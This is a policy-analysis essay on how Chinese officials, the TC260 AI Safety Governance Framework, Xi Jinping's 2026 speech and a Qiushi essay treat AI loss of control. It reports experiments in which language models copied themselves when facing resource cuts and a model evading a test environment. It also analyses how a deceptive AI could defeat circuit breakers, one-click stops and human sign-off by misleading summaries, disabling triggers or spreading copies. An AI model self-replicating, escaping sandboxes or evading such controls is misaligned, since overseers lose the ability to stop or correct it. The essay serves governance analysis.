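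That is possible, but the shared vocabulary has a more ordinary explanation. Chinese officials use the language of monitoring, warning and response for many kinds of emergency. The Third Plenum decision includes monitoring and early warning for biological risks, and Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in China's 2021 ethics guidelines for AI and in the February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan. Xue is an expert on emergency management and lectured the Politburo on it in 2019, so the researchers may have borrowed the language from the state. More importantly, the readout does not mention catastrophic or existential risk, which is the distinctive part of the Paris text.

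Singer also traced Xi's description of AI as a potential "international public good" to a statement that Chinese and foreign scientists issued in Venice in 2024. But as ChinaTalk's analyst points out, the scientists had described AI *safety* as a global public good, because preventing a disaster benefits every country. Xi was talking about AI itself, in a paragraph on helping developing countries acquire it. If Xi's drafters took the phrase from the scientists, they turned an argument for reducing risk into one for spreading the technology.

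Wagner and Zhou considered it plausible but unconfirmed that the session covered frontier risks, meaning severe harms from the most capable models. The readout does not support a much firmer conclusion.

### Sessions since April 2025

The People's Daily Online list, which runs to the 25th session on 28 April 2026, shows no third session on AI. The 27th, on 30 July 2026, was about military modernisation. The topics of the 26th session, held between those dates, and of any session since July are unconfirmed. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports that the State Council, a separate body, held its own study session on AI in February 2026, where Premier Li Qiang called for a "comprehensive push" in innovation, industrial growth and applications.

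The 24th Politburo study session, held on 30 January 2026 on "future industries", came closest to the subject of loss of control. *Qiushi* published the full text of Xi's speech about four months later. Xi repeated the 2025 formula of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response almost word for word, and this time gave examples of the risks: "technology going out of control" (技术失控), breaches of ethics and abuse of data.

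Here Xi does use the word *shikong*, but not specifically about AI. The speech lists quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical machines). The word would cover both a robot that nobody can stop and an engineered microbe that escapes from a factory. The speech suggests that monitoring, warning and response had become a standard formula for new technologies, which weakens the case that the formula came from AI safety researchers.

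The military session in July 2026 had a different emphasis. In Xinhua's readout of the 27th session, Xi called for the military to use more unmanned and intelligent technology and gradually build an "intelligentised" military system. The readout contains no warning about keeping such systems under human control. The Politburo also met on the economy that day. Its statement, as quoted by Harbin's city broadcaster, called for pressing ahead with "AI Plus", the campaign to spread AI through the economy, and developing new forms of "intelligent economy", then briefly called for officials to "improve the AI governance system".

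## The AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 and its 2025 revision

In the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, the standards committee TC260 warned that a future AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people. The Third Plenum decision and the Politburo readouts, which rank much higher, do not describe how an AI system might escape human control. The September 2025 revision of the Framework added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, a principle of "preventing loss of control" and emergency brakes for AI systems. Both versions are voluntary guidance. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026.

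### Who wrote the two versions

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September, during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week and less than two months after the plenum. Its stated purpose is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced the previous October. It does not mention the plenum's promise of a regulatory system for AI safety, perhaps because the drafters had started work before that promise became public.

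Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, at the same annual event. According to the official announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements, along with leading research laboratories, universities and technical bodies close to the government. AI companies therefore helped write advice for their own industry, which probably made the advice more practical but also made costly demands on developers less likely.

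The drafters explained in the preface why the framework needed revising after only a year. They called recent breakthroughs "beyond expectation", according to Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, in the state-run China Daily. They mentioned reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and small, efficient models that anyone can download, which had made AI much easier to deploy.

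### How the Framework works

The Framework pairs risks with remedies. Version 1.0 has five main parts:

| Part | Contents of version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Principles | Four, including "agile governance", which means adjusting measures as risks change |
| Risks | 26, of which 13 are flaws in the technology and 13 arise from its use |
| Technical measures | 21, for developers, service providers and users |
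| Governance measures | Ten, such as registering systems, labelling AI output and training specialists |
| Safety guidelines | 35, divided among developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public |

A table at the end matches each risk to technical measures and each group of risks to governance measures. For example, one risk is that a model will present false content as fact. The technical measures for this risk are to make models easier to explain and to set standards for secure development, and the governance measures for its group include research on explainability.

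"Safety" in this list has the broad sense of the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". It covers biased training data, leaked business secrets, terrorism, "cognitive warfare" and the risk that "certain countries" will cut off China's supply of chips and software.

Version 2.0 kept this structure but changed the classes of risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that version 1.0 had only two, inherent risks (flaws in the technology) and application risks (harms from its use). The revision added derivative risks, which are AI's wider effects on society and the environment. Geopolitechs attributes all three classes to version 1.0, but its official text has only two.

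Version 2.0 also reorganises the safety guidelines by stage of an AI system's life, from research and development to everyday use. Version 1.0 already had 35 guidelines, so Geopolitechs draws too sharp a contrast when it compares version 1.0 to a "declaration" and version 2.0 to an "instruction manual" with more than 30 measures. Version 1.0 even included a guideline that developers should make sure they could return a commercial model to an earlier version, which Geopolitechs gives as an example of the new detail in 2.0.

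### The two loss-of-control passages

In version 1.0, the warning about losing control is the last of the 26 risks and a single sentence long. The corresponding passage in version 2.0 is very similar:

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Class of risk | Ethical risks, within application risks | Derivative risks |
| What leads to it | The fast development of AI | A sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence |
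| What the AI might do | Acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power | The same four things |
| Result | The AI tries to "seize control from humans" | The AI is "vying with humanity for control" |
| Related principle | None | Trustworthy application and preventing loss of control |
| Main remedy | Emergency controls in key sectors | Human control at critical stages; circuit breakers and one-click control |

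The different verbs in the "result" row are weak evidence of a change in meaning. The version 1.0 wording is TC260's official English, while the version 2.0 wording appears to be Jiang's own translation. Jiang's quotation about jobs differs from the official English that Sheehan and Singer quote.

The "leap" is a more substantial addition. If AI improves steadily, regulators can watch for early signs of trouble and adjust the rules, as the principle of agile governance requires. A sudden leap could leave them without time to do either. The drafters had just watched AI develop faster than they expected, and may have concluded that this could happen again on a larger scale.

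Neither passage explains why an AI would want power. Discussions of misalignment usually begin with a system's goals, since gaining resources or avoiding shutdown would help a misaligned system achieve them. The passages instead mention greater intelligence and self-awareness. This makes the danger seem more remote than it may be, because a system does not need to be self-aware to copy itself.

According to AI Safety in China, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab tested 21 language models around the time of version 2.0 in two situations that might lead an agent to copy itself without being told to. In one, demand suddenly rose and extra copies could help the system cope. In the other, the agent faced a cut in its computing resources. The researchers checked whether each model recognised the problem, formed an intention to copy itself, succeeded, and then verified that the copy had achieved its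 purpose. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

The researchers had designed these tests to encourage copying, and making a copy in a test environment is much easier than surviving outside one. Still, the result suggests that at least one of the four behaviours the framework placed "in the future" was already partly observable in laboratories and had an ordinary explanation.

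Version 1.0 also uses "loss of control" in a different sense. A passage on finance, energy, transport and other services lists it, along with degraded performance and interruptions, as a result of improper use or outside attacks. A self-driving car whose steering fails would be an example, though the car is not pursuing any aim of its own.

### What version 1.0 offered as a remedy

The closing table in version 1.0 gives only one technical measure for uncontrollable AI, which is that systems in government departments, critical information infrastructure and areas affecting public safety or health should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". The table recommends the same measure against AI's disruption of traditional views on employment, fertility and education, which suggests the drafters did not design it with a power-seeking system in mind. The measure also does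 not cover systems outside those sectors, including a new model still in its developer's laboratory.

AI Safety in China described version 1.0 as giving "substantial treatment" to frontier risks, but found that its technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at them. The text supports both judgments. Some of its more relevant ideas appear under other headings:

- A governance measure proposes registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities reach "a certain threshold", although TC260 did not set the threshold.
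- Research on explainability should help prevent harm from "unintended decisions made by AI systems", which is close to a description of misalignment.
- Developers should create "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" to keep risks to values and ethics controllable.
- Users in key sectors should keep AI under human authorisation and control, and should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

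The table links explainability research to flaws in models and emergency response to flaws in AI systems, but links neither to uncontrollable AI. The framework includes several measures that would be useful for this problem but does not yet apply them to it.

### Final human authority and emergency stops

Version 2.0 has a new appendix on the basic principles of trustworthy AI, which lists human control first. According to Sheehan and Singer, the appendix calls for a "human control system" at "critical stages" so that people make the final decision. Jiang writes that it also covers value alignment, the effort to make a system's behaviour fit human values.

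The instruction is wider than its counterpart in version 1.0, which addressed only users in key sectors, but its effect still depends heavily on which stages count as critical. If a bank let an AI system assess loan applications and required an employee to approve each loan, the employee would fairly clearly have final authority. With an agent that makes thousands of small decisions an hour, the bank would have to choose which ones to send to a person, and a series of minor steps could add up to something no employee would have approved.

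For "extreme situations", the Framework suggests mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control, which Geopolitechs calls "kill switches". On a stock exchange, a circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices fall too far. An equivalent for AI might cut off a trading agent when its orders exceed a certain rate. One-click control presumably means that a person can stop or take over the system with a single command.

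These are much more concrete than the previous year's "emergency management and control measures", and an inspector could check whether a company had them. A week after version 2.0, however, TC260 issued a practice guideline on AI emergencies that, according to AI Safety in China, does not mention loss of control. It covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, so a company could follow it and still have no plan for an agent that does not stop when instructed.

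### Weapons knowledge

Version 2.0 also covers loss of control over weapons knowledge, which people could obtain even from an obedient system. Version 1.0 had already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

The new text explains how this might happen. According to Jiang, it notes that developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Extremists or terrorists could exploit both. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training modern AI inevitably involves knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

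One proposed remedy, which version 1.0 gave in nearly the same words, is to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training. This would make a model less helpful to a terrorist, but the framework's explanation shows two weaknesses. Much of the basic knowledge is ordinary chemistry and biology, which developers cannot remove without making the model worse at legitimate science. Filtering the training data also does not remove sensitive material from documents that the system retrieves later.

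### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical values learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Chinese companies release many such models, and the government has generally supported this. Version 1.0 encouraged developers to share AI technology on open-source terms, but also noted that a flaw in a foundation model, a general model on which other developers build, could pass to the products based on it.

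Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. The revision repeats the concern about inherited flaws and adds that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". As a countermeasure, it proposes stronger assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, with good reason. An assessment may reveal an accidental flaw before it spreads, but criminals who deliberately retrain a model to be harmful will not submit it for assessment.

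Open weights also limit what an emergency stop can do. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can shut it down for every user at once, but after publishing the weights it can stop only its own copy. Everyone else running a copy would need their own circuit breaker, and people who intend harm would be the least likely to install one.

### Grading a system

Version 1.0 called for grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses. Version 2.0 has a fuller scheme, which grades risk by how intelligent the system is, what it is used for, and on what scale. SESEC lists five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 2.0 calls on regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme.

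Suppose a large province's electricity company uses an AI agent to balance supply and demand. The agent predicts consumption, instructs power stations, and switches lines on and off while staff watch a summary.

The agent should rank well above a program that only makes forecasts in level of intelligence, because it acts on its predictions. How far above is a matter of judgment.

*Use.* Electricity supply is critical infrastructure, and a serious mistake could cut power to hospitals. This factor points towards the top of the range.

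*Scale.* The agent affects everyone in the province, perhaps tens of millions of people. A trial in one small town would rank much lower.

"Major" or "extremely serious" would be a reasonable grade, but choosing between them is guesswork because SESEC gives no thresholds between the levels and no method for combining the factors. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". If the company used the same underlying model to answer questions about bills, the grade would presumably fall, because a wrong answer would do much less harm.

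The scheme works less well for the loss-of-control scenario in the same document. An experimental model inside a company may be more intelligent than anything on the market, even though only a few dozen researchers use it and it has no role in any essential service. It would receive a low grade on two of the three factors, yet a sudden leap in intelligence would probably appear first in such a model. A regulator could solve this by letting the highest factor determine the grade, or by treating intelligence above a certain level as serious whatever the use.

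None of the factors measures how a system tends to behave. Two equally intelligent agents doing the same job for the same number of people would receive the same grade, even if one had tried to avoid shutdown in tests.

### Which countermeasures would work

Most safety equipment deals with ordinary faults, which do not actively work against it. An AI system that resists correction or hides what it is doing is much harder to stop. In July 2024, two months before version 1.0, Xinhua reported on agents that might deceive people, subvert safety measures and escape control, so the problem was familiar in China. The table compares how the main measures in the two versions would perform against ordinary faults and against systems of this kind.

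| Measure | Against an ordinary fault | Against a system that resists or deceives |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency controls in key sectors (1.0) | Depends on what the operator installs | The same |
| Keeping a system within a preset scope (1.0) | Limits the damage | Helps, if other software enforces the limits |
| Switching to human or older methods (1.0) | Works | Works, if staff can still do the job |
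| Returning to an earlier version (both) | Works if the fault is new | Fails if the earlier version has the same tendency |
| Final human decision (mainly 2.0) | Works if people have time to decide | Fails if the system can mislead them |
| Circuit breaker (2.0) | Works for faults that sensors can detect | Works only if the system cannot disable or avoid the trigger |
| One-click control (2.0) | Works once somebody notices | Works only if the system cannot block it and has no copies elsewhere |
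| Alignment with human values (both) | Reduces unwanted behaviour | Would remove the cause, but nobody has a reliable method |

Final human authority depends heavily on honest information. If staff supervise the electricity agent using a summary it wrote, they may approve a harmful plan because the summary makes it look routine. They would need an independent source of information, such as readings taken directly from the power lines. Explainability research could eventually provide another source by showing how a model reached its decision. It may be the most important item in version 1.0 that the document's table does not connect with uncontrollable AI.

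A circuit breaker has a similar weakness. It would catch an agent that suddenly sent ten times its usual number of commands, but not one that misbehaved while sending commands at its usual rate. The breaker would also have to run on equipment the agent could not reach, because an agent that could change its own settings might switch the breaker off.

One-click control is least likely to work in the framework's own scenario, because a system that has already copied itself to other computers will keep running after somebody stops the original. The operator would have to prevent the copying, for example by denying the system passwords and access to outside servers. The closest instruction in version 1.0 is to keep AI systems from offering services beyond their preset scope and to remove features that users might abuse. TC260 intended this to address crime and weapons risks, and the closing table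 does not connect it with loss of control.

The fallback to human or traditional methods is a less obvious protection. An emergency stop is of little use if stopping the system would cause a blackout, because the operator will hesitate to press it. An electricity company that still has trained staff and working manual controls can switch off its agent on mere suspicion. This would work against a deceptive system as well as a faulty one, as long as somebody became suspicious. The company would have to keep paying people to practise work that the AI normally does, which is expensive.

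Two of the measures mostly restate the aim. One calls for effective emergency controls without explaining how to make them effective. The other calls for systems that share human values but leaves unsolved the main research problem, which is how to build them. Both may still be useful as headings for tests in a later standard.

Testing is the largest gap between these measures and a working system of control. Version 1.0 asks developers to test models in sandboxes, isolated environments where mistakes cannot cause harm, and version 2.0 calls for an "AI safety assessment system". Sheehan and Singer point out that the science of measuring AI safety is immature in China and elsewhere. A developer can confirm in a few minutes that a shutdown button works on a cooperative model, but it is much harder to find out whether a model would resist shutdown in a real emergency, when it may behave differently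 than in tests.

### Explanations by Hong Yanqing and Wang Yingchun

Two Chinese specialists wrote commentaries on version 2.0, and both emphasised loss of control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong wrote that the document had brought existential risks into policy considerations, such as people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI developing uncontrollable behaviour. According to Jiang, Hong said the new principle was meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development.

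In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued that the core objective had changed from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance and wrote that the Framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Wang also thought the new class of derivative risks extended AI safety beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content.

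By publishing Wang's commentary, the CAC let a specialist tell officials and companies that human survival was part of the regulator's work on AI. Concern about existential risk was evidently acceptable in official discussion, and the CAC had some reason to promote it.

The commentaries are weaker evidence of the CAC's own priorities. Sheehan and Singer call such explanations useful but "not a perfect proxy" for future regulation. Wang's claim about the core objective also goes beyond the document, because many of the additions have nothing to do with controlling AI. They include falling demand for labour, computing centres' use of electricity, land and water, emotional dependence on chatbots, and tools for detecting deepfakes in government information and court evidence. Hong also discussed more routine matters, such as how the labelling of AI-generated content matched practice in the United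 States and the European Union.

Another official summary gave loss of control less attention. In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article for Science and Technology Daily, Lin (2025) mentioned the need to avoid "uncontrollable risks to human survival and development". But Lin's examples of wider social risks were disinformation, crime and weapons, and the article did not mention that an AI might copy itself or compete with people for control.

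### Loss of control among nearly thirty risks

Loss of control is a small part of the risk list in both versions. In the official English text of version 1.0, the descriptions of the 26 risks total roughly 1,150 words. The description of uncontrollable AI has 32 words, just under 3 per cent of the total, while the one for false and harmful content has 54. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, according to Sheehan and Singer, and AI competing with humans for control is still only one of them.

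The more important change is outside the list. The 2024 framework gave loss of control one sentence and one general remedy. The revision a year later could have simply updated the examples, but it also mentions loss of control in a governing principle, at the top of an appendix and in a set of emergency mechanisms. Because a principle is supposed to guide the whole document, this is better evidence of growing concern than a longer entry would have been.

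However, they did not rank the risks. Sheehan and Singer expect control of politically sensitive content to remain prominent. They also find that China still gives more weight to development than to risk, both in what officials say and in what they do.

According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank later acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low governance priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. That ranking is defensible if progress is gradual, but it is harder to reconcile with version 2.0's warning that the leap might come without notice.

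## Xi Jinping's 2026 speech and the Party theory journal's warning

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said in Shanghai that countries must improve their measures to "forestall loss of control" as AI advances. This was his first known use of the term *shikong* (失控) specifically about AI. TC260 had made preventing loss of control a principle of its voluntary Framework ten months earlier. In November, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, printed an essay warning that AI might form its own goals and threaten human survival. The essay is much more explicit than Xi's speech but has far less authority.

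### Xi's four points

Xi gave the speech at the opening of the World AI Conference, an annual event he had not attended in person before. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, noted that Xi had made his fullest earlier remarks on AI at Politburo study sessions, which outsiders knew only from summaries. This time Xinhua published the whole address, with the English version titled *Full text* (Xi, 2026), and Yunnan province's foreign affairs office posted the Chinese text and the official English version together.

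Xi addressed four points to all countries:

| Point | What Xi asked for |
|---|---|
| Openness and innovation | Open source, sharing, and the use of AI in old and new industries |
| Risk | Attention to "inherent and secondary risks"; laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response; AI "always under human control" |
| Culture | Protection of cultural diversity; AI whose values reflect "humanity's common values" |
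| Global governance | An important role for the United Nations; compatible rules and standards; help for developing countries |

The official English translation says "secondary" risks, but the Chinese term is 衍生风险, which the Framework uses for derivative risks. Xi's drafters seem to have taken their vocabulary from the Framework or from people who knew it, which would mean that it passed from a standards committee up to the general secretary. The wording is only modest evidence of concern about runaway AI, because the Framework's derivative risks also include job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots.

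The request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response repeats what Xi told the Politburo in April 2025. According to the readout of that session, the aim was safe, reliable and controllable AI. In Shanghai, Xi was more specific about control, saying the aims were to secure a safety "bottom line", prevent misuse and ensure that AI always stays under human control.

In his third point, Xi said that countries must shape AI's values with "humanity's common values", a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy. The surrounding sentences are about respect between civilisations rather than how AI systems behave, though English readers could mistake the remark for a reference to alignment.

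The first two points are hard to combine, because nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model. Xi did not say which should take priority. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, concluded that China was not ready to abandon open source despite the safety concerns.

The speech's concrete promises were all about development aid, and Xi announced no agency, budget or deadline for preventing loss of control. Over the next five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, set up cooperation centres with six international groupings, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. Xi also celebrated the founding of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, whose signatories include Russia, Brazil, 12 Asian countries and 10 African ones, according to DW.

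### The sentence on loss of control

The word *shikong* (loss of control) appears once, in the second-to-last paragraph of the speech. Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. The official English translation omits the "the more … the more" structure of the Chinese sentence.

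Xi's adverb (及时) is closer to "promptly" than to "constantly", the official translation. Xi wanted safeguards to keep up with the technology, but he did not suggest slowing the technology down to make this possible.

Elsewhere the official English version makes Xi sound more cautious than the Chinese does. In a paragraph on China's own policy, Xi said the country gives equal weight to development and safety (发展和安全并重). The English says China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which leaves out the equal weight given to development.

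In the same paragraph, Xi compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can gallop a thousand *li* in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, had also compared AI to a horse in July 2023, when he told the Security Council that it must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Keeping human control over AI was therefore already a familiar idea in Chinese diplomacy, and the main novelty in 2026 was that Xi had adopted it.

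Zhang's remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI. MIRI lists Xi's speech first among its evidence that China is willing to coordinate on AI. It writes that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control", which is slightly too strong. Xi asked for measures to prevent this, which implies that it could happen, but he did not describe how AI might escape or how likely that was.

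News reports emphasised different parts of the speech. The Associated Press report by Ng and Chan (2026), *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, focused on international cooperation and Xi's objection to "overstretching" national security. That objection, a familiar complaint about American technology controls, comes at the end of Xi's point on risk. In September, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), described the speech as the moment when the regulators' concern appeared in China's highest-level political messaging. Xi did express the general concern, but he did not mention the details in the Framework, such as AI copying itself and seeking power.

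### How far Xi's concern goes

Arcesati thought that "loss of control" in the speech probably meant AI systems going wrong, but doubted that the phrase showed concern about alignment as AI safety researchers abroad understand it. The term "inherent" risks could be a sign of such concern, since it may refer to flaws in the design of models. The doubt is still reasonable, because a model can have design flaws without pursuing a goal its developers did not intend.

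Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in Xi's speech. Chinese leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks on AI, if at all, but Xi made it the second of four points. Lu attributed this to the progress of Chinese models. When these were well behind American models, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, China also needs to show foreign governments and customers that it shares their concerns.

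Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic. According to Lu, Xi had also given AI safety more attention than usual at a national science and technology conference a few days before the Shanghai speech. This counts against a purely diplomatic explanation, because Xi would have had less reason to raise the subject there if he wanted only to reassure foreigners.

Xi has since repeated his main point, saying in Washington in September that "AI must be kept under human control", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) by SCSP, an American think tank. The phrase seems to have become part of his standard language on AI.

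### The warning in *Qiushi*

The essay appeared in issue 22 of *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. The byline is Qing Yuan (青原), and the title translates as *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Only one sentence in its 17 paragraphs is about AI escaping human control. It follows examples of deepfakes, autonomous weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and Qing Yuan introduces it as "even more alarming" (更令人警惕).

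It makes three claims, each less certain than the one before:

1. Frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints.
2. In the course of an "intelligence explosion", AI may develop goals that do not match human expectations.
3. Major safety risks that threaten human survival might even appear.

The first claim is about the present, whereas the Framework's 2024 and 2025 scenarios concerned future AI. Qing Yuan gives no example of it, but cites incidents from 2026 for the other dangers in the paragraph, including fake audio of political leaders and AI-assisted attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities. Examples of models escaping constraints were available. In August, according to The Straits Times, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

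The second claim describes misalignment, although Qing Yuan does not use the technical term *duiqi*. Qing Yuan suggests that the AI might have goals its makers did not expect and that those goals might endanger people, a step missing from the first two versions of the Framework. But Qing Yuan does not explain how such goals would form or why pursuing them would threaten everyone.

Qing Yuan uses the warning to argue for international cooperation, adding in the next sentence that these risks cross borders quickly and that no country can manage them alone. Later, Qing Yuan criticises "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States, for export controls and exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations. Threats to human survival help this argument because they make American restrictions look reckless as well as unfair. That is a reason to read the warning cautiously, but it does not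 show that Qing Yuan was insincere.

### Translating 智能爆发

The most disputed phrase in the essay is 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*). *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), uses the translation "intelligence explosion" but reports that some Chinese readers understand the phrase as a looser "intelligence burst". The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the English term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He imagined a machine that could design a better machine, which would then design a better one still, until machines far surpassed human intelligence.

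The Chinese term can be read either way. *Baofa* is the everyday word for a volcano erupting or an epidemic breaking out. The ordinary word for a bomb exploding is *baozha* (爆炸), so a writer who wanted the most literal equivalent of Good's term could have used that. In the looser sense, 智能爆发 would mean a sudden surge in what AI can do, whatever the cause.

Other parts of the essay support the reading "explosion". Qing Yuan writes that AI can improve through "autonomous iteration" (自主迭代) and that advanced agents already show signs of "continuous self-evolution" (持续自我进化). Qing Yuan also places the change in goals *during* the surge, which fits the usual argument that people lose track of a self-improving AI's goals as it rewrites itself. But Qing Yuan never describes an AI system designing its successor, and uses "autonomous iteration" rather loosely for the technology in general.

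"Intelligence explosion" is probably the better translation, but readers can easily read too much theory into it. The choice of translation would affect what regulators should watch. If the danger comes from AI improving itself, regulators would need to know how much of their AI research developers have handed over to AI. If it comes from any rapid increase in ability, testing each new model would be a more natural response. The warnings about unexpected goals and human survival are the same in either translation.

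### The remedies

Qing Yuan presents the essay's proposals as ways to carry out Xi's four points. The first proposal is to develop and share technical tools for identifying risks, tracing software flaws and detecting deepfakes. Governments would also use AI in safety tests and emergency response. The aim is for innovation and risk control to advance together, instead of technology always developing faster than governance.

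Qing Yuan next proposes a flexible system of rules in which each country chooses an approach suited to its own conditions. The system would leave industry room to experiment but set safety "red lines" that nobody may cross. Qing Yuan does not say where these lines should be and gives no examples, such as a rule against releasing a model that tries to copy itself. The passage then repeats most of Xi's point on risk almost word for word, including the demand that AI always remain under human control.

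The essay also proposes giving poorer countries computing power, training and simple applications, and holding long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons, algorithms and data protection. According to World Bank figures it cites, a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models and receive 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital.

The last proposal is to start with "low-sensitivity" fields, where governments have less reason to distrust each other. Qing Yuan suggests climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and public services. Success in these areas would build trust for harder negotiations later.

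Distrust between major powers is a reason to start with easier projects such as flood warnings. Qing Yuan says this distrust has blocked cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment, and governments that do not trust each other are unlikely to begin by sharing information about their most advanced models. But cooperating on flood warnings would teach them little about how to stop an AI system that resists control. If frontier models are already breaking away from human constraints, the hardest problem may also be the most urgent. A shared procedure for reporting escapes from test environments would address it more directly, and governments could agree to one without revealing how their models work.

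Qing Yuan does not call for slowing AI development, though a slowdown could also let innovation and risk control advance together. Every measure in the essay would instead speed up governance. This matches government policy. In September, according to SCSP, China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Two months later the Party's own journal warned that AI might threaten human survival, so Chinese officials evidently object to a slowdown, at least when American companies propose it, rather than to the warning itself.

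### Who Qing Yuan is

*Qiushi* gives no job or institution for Qing Yuan, which could be a person's name or a pen name. Party publications often use pen names for groups of writers. Tsai Wen-hsuan, a political scientist at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, explains that these groups present the views of an institution or a senior politician, often under a name that sounds like an ordinary person's. For example, the writing group of the Party's Organization Department uses the name Zhong Zuwen (仲祖文), which sounds almost the same as a shortened form of the group's title. Officials who know the naming convention can tell which department an article comes from.

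The name Qing Yuan, roughly "green plain", does not point as clearly to any institution. *Qiushi*'s editors, a group elsewhere in the Party or a single scholar could have written the essay. Who wrote it matters because a statement from the Central Committee's policy staff would be much stronger evidence of future policy than one academic's opinion.

The essay assigns no tasks to ministries and no duties to companies. Qing Yuan quotes Xi's speech at length and calls his remarks a "guide to action" (行动指南), but the sentence about human survival is not part of any quotation. A Chinese official could therefore cite Xi to argue for keeping AI under human control, but could cite only Qing Yuan to argue that AI threatens human survival.

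### The versions of 27 November

Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website reused much of the essay in two articles, posted less than half a minute apart. Both have the byline 是说新语, the name of a column on the site, and link to the original.

*What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* reprints the first part of the essay, with the sentence on human survival unchanged, but omits the quotation from Xi that Qing Yuan used in the introduction. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable Global AI Governance System* reprints the remedies and Xi's four points. Neither article includes the middle part, on the weaknesses of existing international governance.

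The first article makes it unlikely that the warning was an oversight, because the editors had time to notice the sentence and kept it while cutting other material. They also published it under the site's own byline. The division put the warning and the citation of Xi on separate pages, though the editors may simply have wanted two shorter articles, one on problems and one on solutions. Even so, the second publication ties the warning more closely to the journal, but not to Xi.

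### How much weight to give the essay

According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called the essay's warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The known texts support this. Xi's speech has more authority but does not mention existential risk. Wang Yingchun wrote about humanity's long-term survival in 2025, but on the CAC's website, which has much less authority than *Qiushi* on Party doctrine.

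jacquesthibs also notes a more cautious reading, in which the essay expresses the journal's own view and does not signal a change in policy. An earlier *Qiushi* essay gives some support to this. It appeared the day before Xi's speech, and Arcesati thought it pointed to a broad idea of human control that included preserving people's judgment and power in an age of AI. Arcesati contrasted this with the emphasis on existential risk in international, and especially Western, debates. Four months later the same journal published a warning about exactly that risk. The Party's thinking may have changed in the meantime, but it is at least as likely that *Qiushi* prints several views of what human control means.

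The cautious reading fits the evidence better, but the view of the Central Committee's journal still matters. Its editors have told officials that they may discuss AI as a threat to human survival, which makes it easier for regulators and researchers to propose work on the problem. The case that policy has changed would be much stronger if Xi or a Central Committee document repeated the sentence about survival.

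## The 2026 Framework: from a future scenario to observed behaviour

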